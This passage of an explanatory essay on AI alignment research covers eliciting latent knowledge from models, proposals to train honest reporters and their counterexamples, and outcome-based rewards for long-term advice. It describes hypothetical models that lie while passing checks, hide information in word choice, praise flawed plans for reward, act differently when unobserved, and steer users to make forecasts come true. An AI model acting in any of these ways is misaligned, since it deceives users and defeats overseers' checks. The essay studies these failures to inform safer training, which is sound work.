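The two policies give the same answers in training but must compute them differently, so developers could look at a model's internal activations as well as its answers. In the experiments on logic puzzles, a probe could still separate derivable from underivable goals after the models had stopped giving honest verdicts. But three lie detectors based on internal signals or output probabilities did little better than chance on some lies that models had learned in training.

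The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, invited proposals for training an honest reporter and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave prizes to 32 that survived the counterexamples it had already published. It then described new ways the main families of proposals could fail.

One idea was to reward a reporter for changing its answers when the predictor's internal state changes. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the video is the same, the direct translator gives different answers and earns the reward, while the human simulator has to give the same answer twice. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

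A second idea was to reward answers that help another AI system with a task, since honest answers should contain useful information. *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* describes a related design, in which the predictor has to rely on the reporter's answers. A reporter that only simulated a human would throw away information and make the predictions worse. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, so that "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond's safe" meant different things to the other system but the same thing to a person.

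A third proposal relied on small changes in the world having only small effects on the direct translator's answers. In one example, a thief commits a series of thefts, raising a screen in front of the camera twice as fast each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft the first nine times and then reports that all is well, while the direct translator's answers hardly change. A developer could penalise such jumps, but only with a reliable measure of how much the world has changed. The predictor's activations may not provide one, because if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the sentence even when it describes a very different world.

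The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so it rejected any proposal that had one plausible counterexample. Some of the counterexamples depend on unlucky assumptions, and a rejected method might still make honest models more likely in practice.

### Two motives behind the same good behaviour

The argument about beliefs also applies to motives. Friedl and colleagues first prove a more general result that isn't limited to answering questions. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training, a method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful models may produce one with the wrong goal. That model will be just as capable after training, but it will use its abilities for something the developers didn't want.

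Suppose one model cares how its users fare and another cares only about its reward. In training, users bring business plans with flaws that the evaluators can find. Both models point out the flaws, the first to spare the user a loss and the second to earn a higher score. Later, a user brings a plan with a flaw that the evaluators would have missed. The first model still points it out, but the second praises the plan if praise usually earned high scores in training.

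The difference in motive matters in practice only if the two models would sometimes act differently. They may do so where checking is hard, and that is where people use models most, because a person who could easily check the business plan would need less advice about it.

Motives are harder to investigate than beliefs about the world. A developer can ask a model about something the developer has since learned, such as whether the diamond was in the vault last Tuesday, and check its answer. Asking whether the model cares about its users is less informative, since a model that cares and one that doesn't both have a reason to say yes. To train a probe for motives, a developer would need examples of models whose motives it already knew. Researchers can build models with bad motives on purpose, but a probe trained on those might not work on a model that acquired its motives by accident.

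Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to facts about the outside world, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, and leave out what the AI system is trying to do. Solving it would therefore not reveal a model's motives, but a developer who could learn the true effects of each plan could still reject the harmful ones, whatever the motive behind them.

Developers can also test how a model behaves in situations where it seems to be unobserved. This lets them check more cases, but a model that recognises the test will behave as it does under observation. The most dangerous cases are also the hardest to test realistically. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the most basic problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because a model must reject real catastrophic options, but developers can't safely offer it one for practice.

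### Advice whose results take years to appear

Sometimes trainers can't check an answer until later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, within about one degree of the calculated position. Trainers can likewise sometimes check a forecast or a piece of advice after the event.

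Suppose a 40-year-old accountant asks a model whether to retrain as a nurse. An evaluator can judge right away whether the reply is clear and considers her savings, but whether the advice was good depends partly on how she is doing in five or ten years. Training only on the immediate rating rewards advice that sounds good when it is given.

Reddy M and Karmakar propose basing the final reward on real outcomes. The model would express its reasoning as claims with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an accountant who retrains as a nurse will still be nursing three years after she qualifies. Such outcomes arrive too late for an immediate reward, so a second model, trained to predict real outcomes, estimates the probability of each claim. The first model gets a provisional reward based on that estimate. When the outcome is known, the claim is scored with a proper scoring rule. Under the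 Brier score, the penalty for the 70% forecast is 0.09 if she is still nursing and 0.49 if she isn't. The outcome also becomes training data for the second model.

Until a claim settles, the second model is only another evaluator. If it gives the accountant a 60% chance, the first model gets the highest immediate reward by also stating 60%, whatever it believes. If the second model's errors are predictable, the first model would therefore learn to predict its verdicts. Later outcomes have to correct those errors faster than the first model learns to exploit them.

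The proposal includes an alarm for this. It measures the average distance between the estimates and the outcomes (1 or 0), and reduces the weight of the immediate rewards when the distance is too large. This measure can favor overconfident estimates. If an event has a true probability of 60%, an estimate of 0.6 is 0.48 away from the outcome on average, while an estimate of 1 is only 0.4 away. A squared distance would avoid this. Reddy M and Karmakar report that their alarm failed its first test, though they don't attribute the failure to this flaw in their summary of the results.

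The main idea did better in their small experiments. They repeated the run in which a crude scorer had ruined a model's programs, but kept updating the scorer with real test results for 10% of the programs. The true reward ended about six times as high as in the original run. Using the same number of verdicts from a model judge instead worked less well. In separate tests, improving a scorer took about a tenth as many results when they came from programs the current system had chosen rather than random ones.

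All these outcomes came from running a program, which takes moments. If results took five years, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the first ones arrived, and people's circumstances might have changed too much for the results to apply to new users. The results would also be harder to interpret. The accountant might do badly because her hospital closed, and nobody can observe how she would have done if she had stayed in accounting. Comparing many similar people would reduce the effect of bad luck, but someone would still have to decide whether to measure income, health or satisfaction, and she may value these differently at 50 than at 40.

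Reddy M and Karmakar argue that a model can only predict reality and can't game it. This is plausible for a test on a separate computer, but a model's advice can change the outcome it predicts. A model that forecasts that the accountant will give up nursing could make its forecast come true by discouraging her. Developers can also check predictions only against records, which may be wrong. If nobody discovers that the diamond in the vault is a fake, the records will show that it was safe.

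A model rewarded only for accurate forecasts could recommend a terrible course of action, correctly forecast that it would go badly and still receive full marks. To reward the advice itself, a developer would have to base the reward on how well the user's life went, which would give the model a reason to influence events over many years. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* warns that enough training of this kind could favour models that seek resources and power, since these are useful for almost any long-term goal. Its author had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe from this source at 20–25%. A developer could avoid that incentive by rewarding only the forecasts and letting the user choose between the options, but the model would then have no incentive to suggest good options.
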